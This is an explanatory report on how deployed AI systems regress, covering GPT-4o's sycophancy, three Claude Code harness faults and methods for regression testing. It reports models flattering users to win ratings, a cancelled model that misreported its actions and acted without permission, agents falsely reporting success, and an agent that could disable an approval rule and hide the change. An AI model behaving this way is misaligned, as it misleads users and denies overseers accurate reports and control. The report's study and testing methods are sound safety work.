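Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change adds user ratings to the reward, so that they count for 30% and the main signal for 70%, the honest answer still wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If a second change then makes flattering answers slightly more charming and raises their rating to 1.0, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.71. The second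 change would make no difference if ratings weren't part of the reward.

Before the launch, OpenAI checked the combined model in four ways:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results were generally good.
- Expert testers talked to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.
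- Safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact), but mainly to track progress, not to stop a launch.
- In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

None of the required tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. A few testers were uneasy about the model, but its numbers were good, and OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this the biggest mistake, because OpenAI trusted automated evaluations and A/B tests over its experts.

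The A/B test was also badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. A model that has learned to win approval tends to do well on that test, just as Meta's chatbot got more heart reactions by saying goodbye. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

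OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it on Friday. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

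The new prompt couldn't remove what the model had learned, but it allowed time for the slower repair. The faster-changing layers may also have contributed to the fault. OpenAI has seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that memory increases it broadly.

### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the 2026 complaints to three separate changes. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

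The first change was to effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does on a request. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that effort affects how long the model thinks, how many files it reads, and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. Anthropic had set the default to high in February, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so the company lowered the default to medium on March 4. The second change, on March 26, was supposed to make it cheaper and faster to return to an old session, but it contained a bug. The third, on April 16, was a system prompt instruction to write less.

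| Dates in 2026 | What was wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 26 | Lower default effort | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| March 26 to April 7 | Lower default effort and the bug | The same users, and anyone who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| April 7 to 10 | The bug | Anyone who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| April 10 to 16 | None of the three | Nobody, if they had installed the corrected version |
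| April 16 to 20 | The length limit | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Two programmers using the same model in early April could therefore have had quite different experiences. The overlap also made the effects of a fix hard to see. Restoring high effort on April 7 did not help someone whose main problem was the bug, so that person could reasonably have concluded that effort had never been the cause. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

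Testing partly caught the first fault. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company decided this was a good trade, a decision it now calls wrong. A small average loss can hide a large one for some users. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy and unaffected, while success on the hard 10% falls from 60% to 40%. The average falls by only two percentage points, but a programmer who uses the agent only for hard problems loses a third of the successes.

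Anthropic told users about the new default in a message inside the program and later made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, medium.

### How the bug discarded the model's reasoning

The harness normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation history, so its reasons for each edit remain available to the model later. Anthropic's servers also cache a processed copy of the recent conversation so that they don't have to process the whole history again for every message. They delete this copy after a period of inactivity. If the user comes back later, the servers have to process the full history again, which counts toward the user's usage. In an extreme example reported by InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that with 900,000 tokens in the context, the first message after an hour's break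 uses up a significant part of the user's allowance.

Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by removing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. In an invented example, the bug worked like this:

1. In the morning, the model works out that a refund function must round each amount before converting it to another currency. It edits the code, and its reasoning stays in the history next to the edit.
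2. The programmer takes a long lunch, and the server deletes the cached copy.
3. The programmer returns and sends a message. The harness tells the server to keep only the latest block of reasoning and discard the rest, as Anthropic intended.
4. The harness should now go back to sending all new reasoning. Instead, it repeats the order to discard on every later turn, so each new block of reasoning replaces the one before it.
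5. The programmer sends another message while the model is in the middle of using a tool. This counts as a new turn, so the model loses even its reasoning about the work in progress.

The history still shows that the model moved the rounding step, but not why, so the model may move it back. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Discarding the reasoning also meant that the history no longer matched the cached copy, so the server had to process it again. Anthropic believes this is why some users ran out of their allowance faster than expected.

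The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that reopened an old session and sent one message would have passed, because the fault began with the second message. Two unrelated experiments also hid the fault. One ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause and released the fix on April 10.

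Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026) normally worked in them. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, he says he had 11 open at the time and estimates that he spends more time in them than in new sessions. He may be unusual, but people who leave an agent's sessions open for days are also likely to be its heaviest users.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer Opus 4.7 model and had access to all the relevant code repositories, but missed it with Opus 4.6. The extra repositories probably mattered because the bug came from how Claude Code, the programming interface and the model's reasoning worked together.

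### The length limit and the 3% drop

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic therefore added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions in the evaluations Anthropic chose, and the company released the new prompt with the model on April 16.

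During its investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line on April 20. Anthropic hasn't named the evaluation, given a margin of error or said whether the 3% drop is relative or in percentage points.

Such a line could do damage because a coding agent often explains its next step between tool calls, and a model that has to be brief may skip some of the thinking along with the words. Anthropic had written the limit to deal with a habit of Opus 4.7, so the older models lost quality needlessly.

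One user reported on Reddit that the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and InfoQ treats this as confirmed. But the phrases the user quotes, such as "short and concise", are different from the two limits on word count. The prompt may have contained several such instructions. Anthropic says the limit caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes.

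### What the companies know and what they suspect

OpenAI knows that the updated GPT-4o was sycophantic, that its launch tests didn't measure sycophancy, and that some testers had doubts. It is less sure of the cause. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". To find out which changes mattered, it would have to train versions of the model that each leave out one change, then compare them. It has published no such comparison.

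It isn't clear how new the thumbs reward was. OpenAI described thumbs ratings in its first statement as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so the April update may only have given them more influence. Willison, however, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using this data for the first time after collecting it for years.

Anthropic has better evidence than OpenAI for what caused its faults, because a harness is easier to examine piece by piece than a set of weights. Its engineers could find the faulty code and delete a single line from the prompt without training anything. They haven't shown that the three changes account for all the complaints. Fortune (2026) reported widespread dissatisfaction on April 14, when by Anthropic's dates none of the three faults was active. Those users may have been describing earlier weeks or running old versions, but there may also have been a fourth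 cause.

Cherny himself had suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how long to think on each turn. In the Hacker News discussion *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, he wrote that he had read five of one user's transcripts. Every request had used high effort, so the lower default couldn't be to blame. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up details, such as a software version, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny said his team was investigating. Anthropic had made adaptive thinking the default on February 9, but the company's later account of the three faults doesn't mention it.

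Outside analysis hasn't settled the matter. Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it straight away. According to InfoQ, the symptoms she describes closely match Anthropic's three causes. Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, objected to an analysis that put the drop in thinking at about 67% by late February, before the first of the three changes. He pointed out that the program can leave the model's thinking out of the files it saves on a user's computer, so measurements based on those files may understate how much thinking took place. He also said Anthropic had carefully evaluated adaptive thinking and medium effort before making them the defaults.

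Some users suspected that Anthropic's real aim was to save computing power. The company denied this when Axios asked about the effort setting for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). The cost it cited in its published reasons was the cost to users of resuming a session. Outsiders cannot check which consideration took priority.

### Which causes did the two cases share?

Both companies had tests that were good at finding the problems they expected. OpenAI's covered mathematics and malicious users, and Anthropic's covered ordinary sessions and a limited set of coding tasks. Both companies also approved changes that looked safe but were harmful in combination with the rest of the training or the rest of the prompt. Testing each part separately can't rule this out. Lin and colleagues found the same problem when their new system prompt made an agent worse until they added the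 matching tools.

The companies differed in what they could learn from users. At OpenAI, user ratings helped cause the fault and then made the faulty model look good. At Anthropic, users found the faults before the company's tests did, and Anthropic credits the people who sent reports or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. Bug reports usually come from people who have checked the work and can describe what is wrong with it, while a thumbs-up records only how someone feels about an answer at that moment. Flattery rarely prompts such reports because the users who could report it are enjoying it.

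Staff can also warn of faults, but only if they use the same product as everyone else. At Anthropic, many used a different build. OpenAI had faced the same risk six months earlier, when users complained that its coding agent, Codex, was getting worse. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), Tibo and the Codex team report that neither their own use nor their main product measurements had shown a problem. They moved all employees to the setup customers had and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off for some users.

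Unlike Anthropic's three faults, the ones the Codex team found were all small. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the team stopped using it. The model became less accurate each time the harness compacted a session's history, and a growing share of sessions involved compaction. A bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also tested two months of prompt changes and ruled them out as a cause. It believes the small faults combined with gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction.

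### Did the companies keep their promises?

| Problem | What OpenAI promised in May 2025 | What Anthropic promised in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that were too narrow | Add sycophancy tests to the launch process and test behaviour more widely | Run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep measuring the effect of each line |
| Warnings from people | Give testers' judgement more weight, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B test looks good | Have more staff use the exact public version |
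| Faults that appear only in use | Let volunteers try some updates before launch | Use trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could make the model less capable |
| Changes that reach the wrong users or slip past review | No specific promise | Apply model-specific instructions only to that model, and give the code reviewer access to more repositories |
| Poor communication | Announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations | Explain product decisions on a dedicated X account and on GitHub |

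OpenAI's promise to block launches has the clearest evidence. In September 2026 the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but worse in two other ways. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when this might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reported the decision and quoted OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

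In May 2025, OpenAI had said that its tests for deception mostly didn't block launches, so this is a real change. It's still unclear what the company would do about another faulty update like the one to GPT-4o, because a new model gets more scrutiny than a routine update, and an agent that hides its actions is easier to recognise as dangerous than a chatbot that is slightly too agreeable.

A less reassuring incident came to light between these two decisions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many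 mentions as other responses.

The cause was again a reward, this one meant to make the model sound nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to responses without the nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as training examples. No test score fell sharply enough to raise an alarm. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of the model's verbal habits.

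OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore instructed the model's coding agent to avoid goblins. As with GPT-4o, the company used a line of text to control a behavior in the weights, but this time it had no older version of the new model to go back to. The investigation also gave OpenAI new tools for tracing such behaviors to their source.

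Anthropic's reforms are harder to check from outside, because most of them concern internal tests and the software its staff use. Its *Claude Code changelog* shows how much there is to test, with about 130 new versions released between April 20 and September 18, 2026, close to one a day. That pace is consistent with Anthropic's promise of trial periods, which covers only changes that could make the model less capable. But Anthropic has to recognise those changes in advance, and it had not expected the March 26 update to affect the model's work.

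The other main complaint was about communication. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised the company for taking seven weeks to explain the decline, and argued that developers need information during an incident. "Silence" is a fair description of how Anthropic handled two of the changes, which users could detect only by their effects, but it is too strong for the effort setting, which Anthropic had announced and Cherny had discussed in public.

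Even a company that listens carefully to its users will hear less from those who run agents unattended. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that someone working with the agent can see a drop in quality and correct it, but in an automated pipeline, where each task builds on the last, the mistake may not surface until three tasks later.

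## How can a system that changes every day be tested for regressions?

When a system changes every day, a test that takes a week finishes too late to be useful. Developers therefore combine several quicker tests, each of which misses some kinds of fault. All of these tests depend on knowing which version of the system produced each answer.

### Recording the version behind each answer

Suppose the payments company's coding assistant writes good refund tests on Monday and broken ones on Friday. In between, the operator edited the system prompt, the model provider began releasing a new checkpoint under the same model name, and the assistant saved several notes. If the company kept only the requests and answers, it can't rule out any of these changes as the cause, and it can't rerun Monday's version because nobody knows exactly what that version included.

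A version record narrows the search. For each answer, the harness stores the version of every part that could have affected it.

| Part | Monday's answer | Friday's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model, as the provider reports it | Checkpoint 41 | Checkpoint 41 |
| System prompt | Version 12 | Version 13 |
| Tool descriptions and permissions | Version 6 | Version 6 |
| Notes in the context | 5 and 9 | 5, 9 and 17 |

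The new checkpoint had not reached this user yet, so the likely causes are the prompt and note 17, unless something outside the system changed, such as the company's code. The company can rerun Friday's request with the old prompt, then without the note.

Such a record needs more than the model's name. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. The agent-auditing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore logs both the model the developer requested and the one the provider reports using. It also saves the complete context before every model call.

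Memory needs a more detailed record, because an entry can stay in the store for months without reaching the model. The recorder in *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) links each retrieved entry to the model call that included it, and logs every creation, update and deletion.

An agent that can edit its own settings may also be able to falsify the record of those settings. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that an agent could disable an approval rule and omit the change if the system generates its own description. Comparing that description with independent logs would reveal the omission. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, captures network traffic instead of relying on the agent software's own logs.

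*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that retrieved documents and tool outputs may be too large or too private to keep in full. A developer can instead store a short fingerprint of a text, which shows whether the text changed but can't be used to restore it.

### What each kind of test can catch

| Method | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks | Losses on known kinds of work | Work that nobody thought to include |
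| Replay of past sessions | Faults in realistic situations, including past incidents | New uses, and later turns that differ from the recording |
| Removing one change at a time | The change responsible for a fault | A fault that either of two changes would cause alone |
| Release to a small share of users | Faults that appear only in real use | Rare faults, and harm that users don't notice |
| Waiting period | Delayed faults | Faults slower than the wait |
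| Rollback | Nothing, but it limits the damage | Notes already saved and actions already taken |

For the fixed tasks, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small set drawn from core workflows and past failures. These tests run automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or the main documents change. They check for new factual errors or weakened refusals, but allow the wording to vary. Checking actions is often easier than checking text. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) gives the example of a test that asks in English, Chinese and German for events in Munich. It passes if the agent calls the right tool with the right city.

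Replay tests a change against a recorded run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents software that saves the input and output each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. In one of the paper's examples, a request to sell about $1,000 of stock led a tool to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. To test a repair, the software runs the new tool code on the model's recorded order and checks that the tool blocks the sale.

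Replay correctly classified the faulty and repaired code in all six of Chawla and Koul's incidents. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Replay detected 51 of them, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. Most of the others either affected code that the recorded input never reached or didn't change the decision on that input, so a recording protects against little beyond the incident it captured. The agents used simulated models with fixed outputs, so the experiment can't show how well replay handles a real model's randomness.

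A developer can instead replay past conversations and let a new model answer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last response and generating a new one with the unreleased model. Graders then count unwanted behaviours, such as lying about tool use. The studies covered about 1.3 million conversations. Replayed conversations are also hard for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all traditional tests.

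Replay's forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed a lot. In 13 cases where a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction in 12, compared with seven for a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. But Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that across all 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. Replay may therefore be less useful for testing a small daily update than for testing a new model.

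The worst forecast was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the live service. The main tests also left out business customers, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, and each replay covered only one response. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

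Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools and gave it access to the original files and a database of past tool responses. A model asked to tell these simulated sessions from real ones did little better than guessing.

Removing changes one at a time, as Anthropic did with the lines of Claude Code's prompt, can mislead developers. If two lines both contain an instruction to be brief, deleting just one may change nothing, and a developer could wrongly conclude that neither caused the regression.

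Releasing an update to a small share of users exposes it to situations that testers didn't imagine. The chance of finding a fault this way depends on traffic. If a product has a million sessions a day and 1% of them use the new version, a fault that affects one session in 10,000 has a 63% chance of occurring at least once on the first day. Someone must then notice it. The metrics used to judge the update must also be sound, because a faulty model can score well on poor ones, as OpenAI's sycophantic model did in its A/B test.

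A waiting period gives slow faults time to appear, such as the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions left idle for an hour. At Cursor's pace, a one-day wait would hold back about five checkpoints. It would also make the training data several versions old, but live reinforcement learning works best on data from the current version.

Rolling back an update can also cause a regression. If an agent has spent a week learning to use a new version of a tool, restoring the old version makes those lessons wrong. The developer has to either roll back the agent's memory too or test the restored tool with the newer memory.

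### Regressions that an average hides

A negative flip is a task that the old version solved and the new version fails. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of previously solved tasks that the new version gets wrong:

negative flip rate = P(new version fails | old version succeeded)

Suppose the old version solves 80 of 100 tasks. The new version also solves 80, but it fails 12 that the old one solved and solves 12 that the old one failed. The average is unchanged, but the negative flip rate is 12/80 = 15%. If those 12 tasks all involve refunds, the new version fails at refund tasks the payments company relied on.

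Real updates produce such flips even when they improve the average. Sheng and Lu compared pairs of open models with seven to nine billion weights. In the five main pairs, the newer model's average accuracy was 4 to 20 points higher. On a set of programming problems, the older models solved 43 to 125, and each newer model failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. In another example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

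Some apparent regressions are due to chance, because an agent can solve a task once and fail it on the next attempt without any update. In the simulated bank test by Tablan and colleagues, when Mistral Large ran without memory, 39% of its successes would have looked like regressions on the next attempt.

Cacioli separated luck from real change by asking each model 2,000 questions ten times. Average accuracy rose 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. By his measure, 15.3% of questions reliably improved and 12.7% reliably got worse. The older Llama 3 and its successor showed a similar pattern, with an average gain of 1.6 points. However, the paper gives two conflicting counts of the questions that got worse, 10.3% and 13.5% of the total.

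Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that Qwen's number of declines was within the range that shuffling produced. This is probably weak evidence about whether the declines were luck, because swapping the labels on a question turns a real improvement into a real decline. The size of the changes is better evidence, since the typical shift among the Qwen questions that changed was nine correct answers out of ten, far more than random variation would normally produce.

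For the Llama pair, a test that asked each question once showed no change on 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the questions it flagged had not reliably changed. Cacioli estimates that three attempts per question are enough for fairly reliable results.

The losses were also concentrated in particular subjects. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, while both improved in the other three subjects tested. Developers can look for such losses by scoring related tasks in groups. *CASPER* (2026) groups tasks automatically, because a single failure may be chance and an overall average is too coarse. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) found in *Test Before You Deploy* that tests aimed at particular risks could reveal regressions that overall scores missed. They recommend blocking any update that fails a required test.

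Sheng and Lu also tried to predict flips while the model was running, so that the system could send risky requests back to the old version. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions, while the difference between the two models' predictions helped more often with code. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model produced a clear gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases they highlight. The old model corrected some flips but also gave wrong answers to some requests that the new one would have answered correctly.

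### How many tasks does a test need?

Suppose an update lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference in either direction when there is none. If each version runs a separate random sample of tasks, the number needed for each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77, the required sample size is 7.85 × (0.1600 + 0.1771) / 0.0009, or about 2,940 tasks per version.

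Running both versions on the same tasks takes far fewer, because a task that both solve or both fail says nothing about which is better. Let d be the share of tasks on which the outcomes differ, and δ the fall in the success rate. Then:

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

If d = 0.10 and δ = 0.03, the result is (0.620 + 0.265)² / 0.0009, or about 870 tasks. On average, the new version would fail about 57 tasks that the old one solved and solve about 30 that the old one failed. A simpler formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses √(d − δ²) in both places and gives about 864 tasks.

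The saving depends on how often the versions agree. If outcomes differ on 20% of tasks, the test needs about 1,740 tasks. Randomness in the agent also raises d, so a developer may have to run each task several times. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that using the same tasks for both systems typically cut the number of tasks required by a factor of 2.15. The saving in the worked example is larger, as expected for two successive versions of one system.

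Many test sets are much smaller than this. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) cites common advice to assemble 10 to 50 cases covering unusual situations and known failures. Such a set can confirm that a particular bug hasn't returned. But with 50 tasks, a developer has a good chance of detecting a fall only if it is at least about 15 percentage points, assuming the update fixes nothing.

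Larger tests of agents can be expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that running each of 50 scenarios 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per complex run. Simple runs cost much less, and the paper's own experiments cost $227 in total for 7,605 runs.

### False alarms when releases are frequent

A release every five hours means 168/5 = 33.6 releases a week. If the test wrongly reports a difference for 5% of harmless releases, it produces 33.6 × 0.05 = 1.7 false alarms a week. In a two-sided test, about half of these will look like improvements. If each release has to pass ten independent tests with the same error rate, a harmless release has a 40% chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

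Engineers who investigate two false alarms a week may start to ignore alarms. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would mean about one every three weeks, but the test on shared tasks would then need about 1,300 tasks instead of 870.

Small losses can also add up across frequent releases. If each release lowers success by 0.1 points, no practical test will detect the difference between one release and the next, but more than 30 releases in a week will lower success by more than three points. The developer can catch this by comparing each release with last week's version as well as the previous one.

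Checking results as they arrive and stopping once they look bad can save time, but it causes more false alarms. With an ordinary test, five equally spaced checks raise a 5% false-alarm rate to about 14%, because each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a regression. Sequential testing sets stricter rules that allow for repeated checks.

The oldest version is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Assume the old version's success rate is known to be 80%, and the developer wants to know whether the new one has fallen to 77%:

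1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each success, multiply the score by 0.77/0.80 = 0.9625. After each failure, multiply it by 0.23/0.20 = 1.15.
3. If the score reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16, report a regression.
4. If it falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21, accept the update.
5. Otherwise, run another task.

Twenty failures in a row would be enough for the sequential test to report a regression. On average, the test needs about 510 tasks if nothing has changed and 700 if success has fallen to 77%. A comparable test with a fixed number of tasks needs about 1,140. In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test cut the number of runs by 78%. His system can also return "inconclusive" when the evidence supports neither a pass nor a failure.

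A newer approach uses e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the claim that nothing has changed, in a game that is fair if the claim is true. Someone who starts with $1 in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the developer can check after every task and report a regression if the winnings reach $20. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), Wald's test becomes a test of this kind if it has no lower limit for accepting the update.

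Kotawala found that allowing checks at any time roughly doubled the threshold that a difference had to pass. The guarantee covers only one comparison, so a developer who starts a new test for each of 34 weekly releases still has 34 chances of a false alarm.

### Changes that cause harm only together

Each change can be present or absent, so three independent changes make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Testing the original system and each change alone covers four of them. The three pairs and the full set remain untested, although users will get the full set. Ten changes make 1,024 combinations.

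Suppose the original system succeeds at 80% of tasks, and a new prompt and a new tool each raise this to 81% when added alone. If the changes worked independently, the two together should give about 82%. If they give 74% instead, the interaction is 74 − 81 − 81 + 80 = −8 points.

Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring one change, because the result combines the random error of four versions instead of two. If each version is tested on a separate sample, detecting a three-point interaction takes about twice as many tasks per version as detecting a three-point change. It takes less data to test the full combination first and break it down only if it does badly, starting with the parts that directly affect each other.

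Tools and memory are one such pair. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models use a simulated calendar, task list and mail service. In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting and correctly listed the participants under "attendees". The calendar then renamed that field "guests". The new name appeared in the tool's definition, but the agent repeated its old call. The calendar accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, so it created an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting.

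| What the documentation covers | No earlier task | Earlier task on the current version | Earlier task on the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent needs | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| The range of a value but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Testing the new calendar with a fresh agent would reveal few problems if the documentation was complete, and testing the agent's memory with the old calendar would reveal none. Only a test that combined the old memory with the new calendar would expose the fault. That test would also have to check the calendar itself rather than rely on the agent's report, because with complete documentation the agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

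Announcing the update raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling the agents to read back what the service had stored raised it to 91%, but more than doubled model calls. The services were small and each change affected one detail, so the figures may not apply to commercial products. But Xu and colleagues found the problem with every form of memory they tried, and it got worse as the agents gained experience with the old version.

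### Testing agents with months of private memory

If a million users each have a private memory, the operator is running a million versions of the system, and it can test a new model or prompt with only a few of those memories before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the contents of real memories are harder to reproduce than their size. A developer could generate an equally large memory store, but in real memories one event leads to another over months. For example, a preference in March might lead to a decision in April that causes a problem in June. Reproducing such chains before release is probably impractical.

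Synthetic memories are still useful for testing known risks. A tester can add an outdated address, two contradictory instructions or a misleading record of user ratings, and see what the agent does. But invented memories can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Xu and colleagues gave agents a history of an earlier task, then changed the tool. When the agents had done the earlier task themselves, they succeeded 46% of the time after the change. When the researchers wrote the history and included a step that checked the result, the agents copied the check along with the rest, and success was 88%. Without that step, the handwritten history gave 58%, which was still too high.

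Copies of real memories avoid that problem, if users consent. The operator can make two identical copies of a store, run the old version with one and the new version with the other, then delete both. Tablan and colleagues used frozen stores, which agents could read but not change, so that earlier attempts couldn't affect later ones. Freezing a store makes the comparison repeatable, but it doesn't show what the new version would write. The new version could answer every question correctly today while saving notes that cause mistakes next week. To catch this, the operator has to run the agent through a long series of tasks with a copy it can change.

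The sample also has to include enough people. Ten tasks that use one person's memory provide less evidence than ten tasks from ten people, because one bad note in that memory can affect all ten tasks. The usual correction multiplies the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks per person and r measures how similar the outcomes are for tasks from the same person. With ten tasks per person and r = 0.1, the 870 tasks become about 1,650, from 165 people. Even then, the test estimates the average effect across users and can't show that the update is safe for any one of them.

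Operators can keep testing agents after release, but testing every one would be expensive. According to the essay, companies may simply test without realistic memories and hope the results carry over. The essay expresses cautious optimism that this will be enough for agents that learn through text and can change only within limits. The results on outdated tool memories are a reason for more caution.

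### When the test set wears out

A test loses value each time developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions all have a true success rate of 80%, and a developer runs each on a different random sample of 400 tasks. Each measured score will typically be off by about two points, and the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average. If the developer releases that version, its true success rate will still be 80%. Reusing the same 400 tasks doesn't solve this, because the developer may then pick the version that happens to suit those tasks. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested improved harnesses on tasks that had played no part in the search for improvements, they found no average gain.

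An agent that learns can also fit itself to the test. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* warns that this is especially likely if the agent learns from the evaluation itself. For example, an agent that saves notes during a test may remember the answers next time. Testing on a disposable copy prevents this, as does scoring each task before the agent learns from it, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did. Neither method stops developers from tuning the system to a familiar set of tasks.

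Developers can test every release on one set of tasks, keep a second set secret for occasional checks, and regularly add new tasks from recent sessions. If scores rise on the first set but not on the second, the developers are probably tuning the system to those tasks. They still need to keep some old tasks unchanged so they can tell whether the system has improved or the tasks have become easier.

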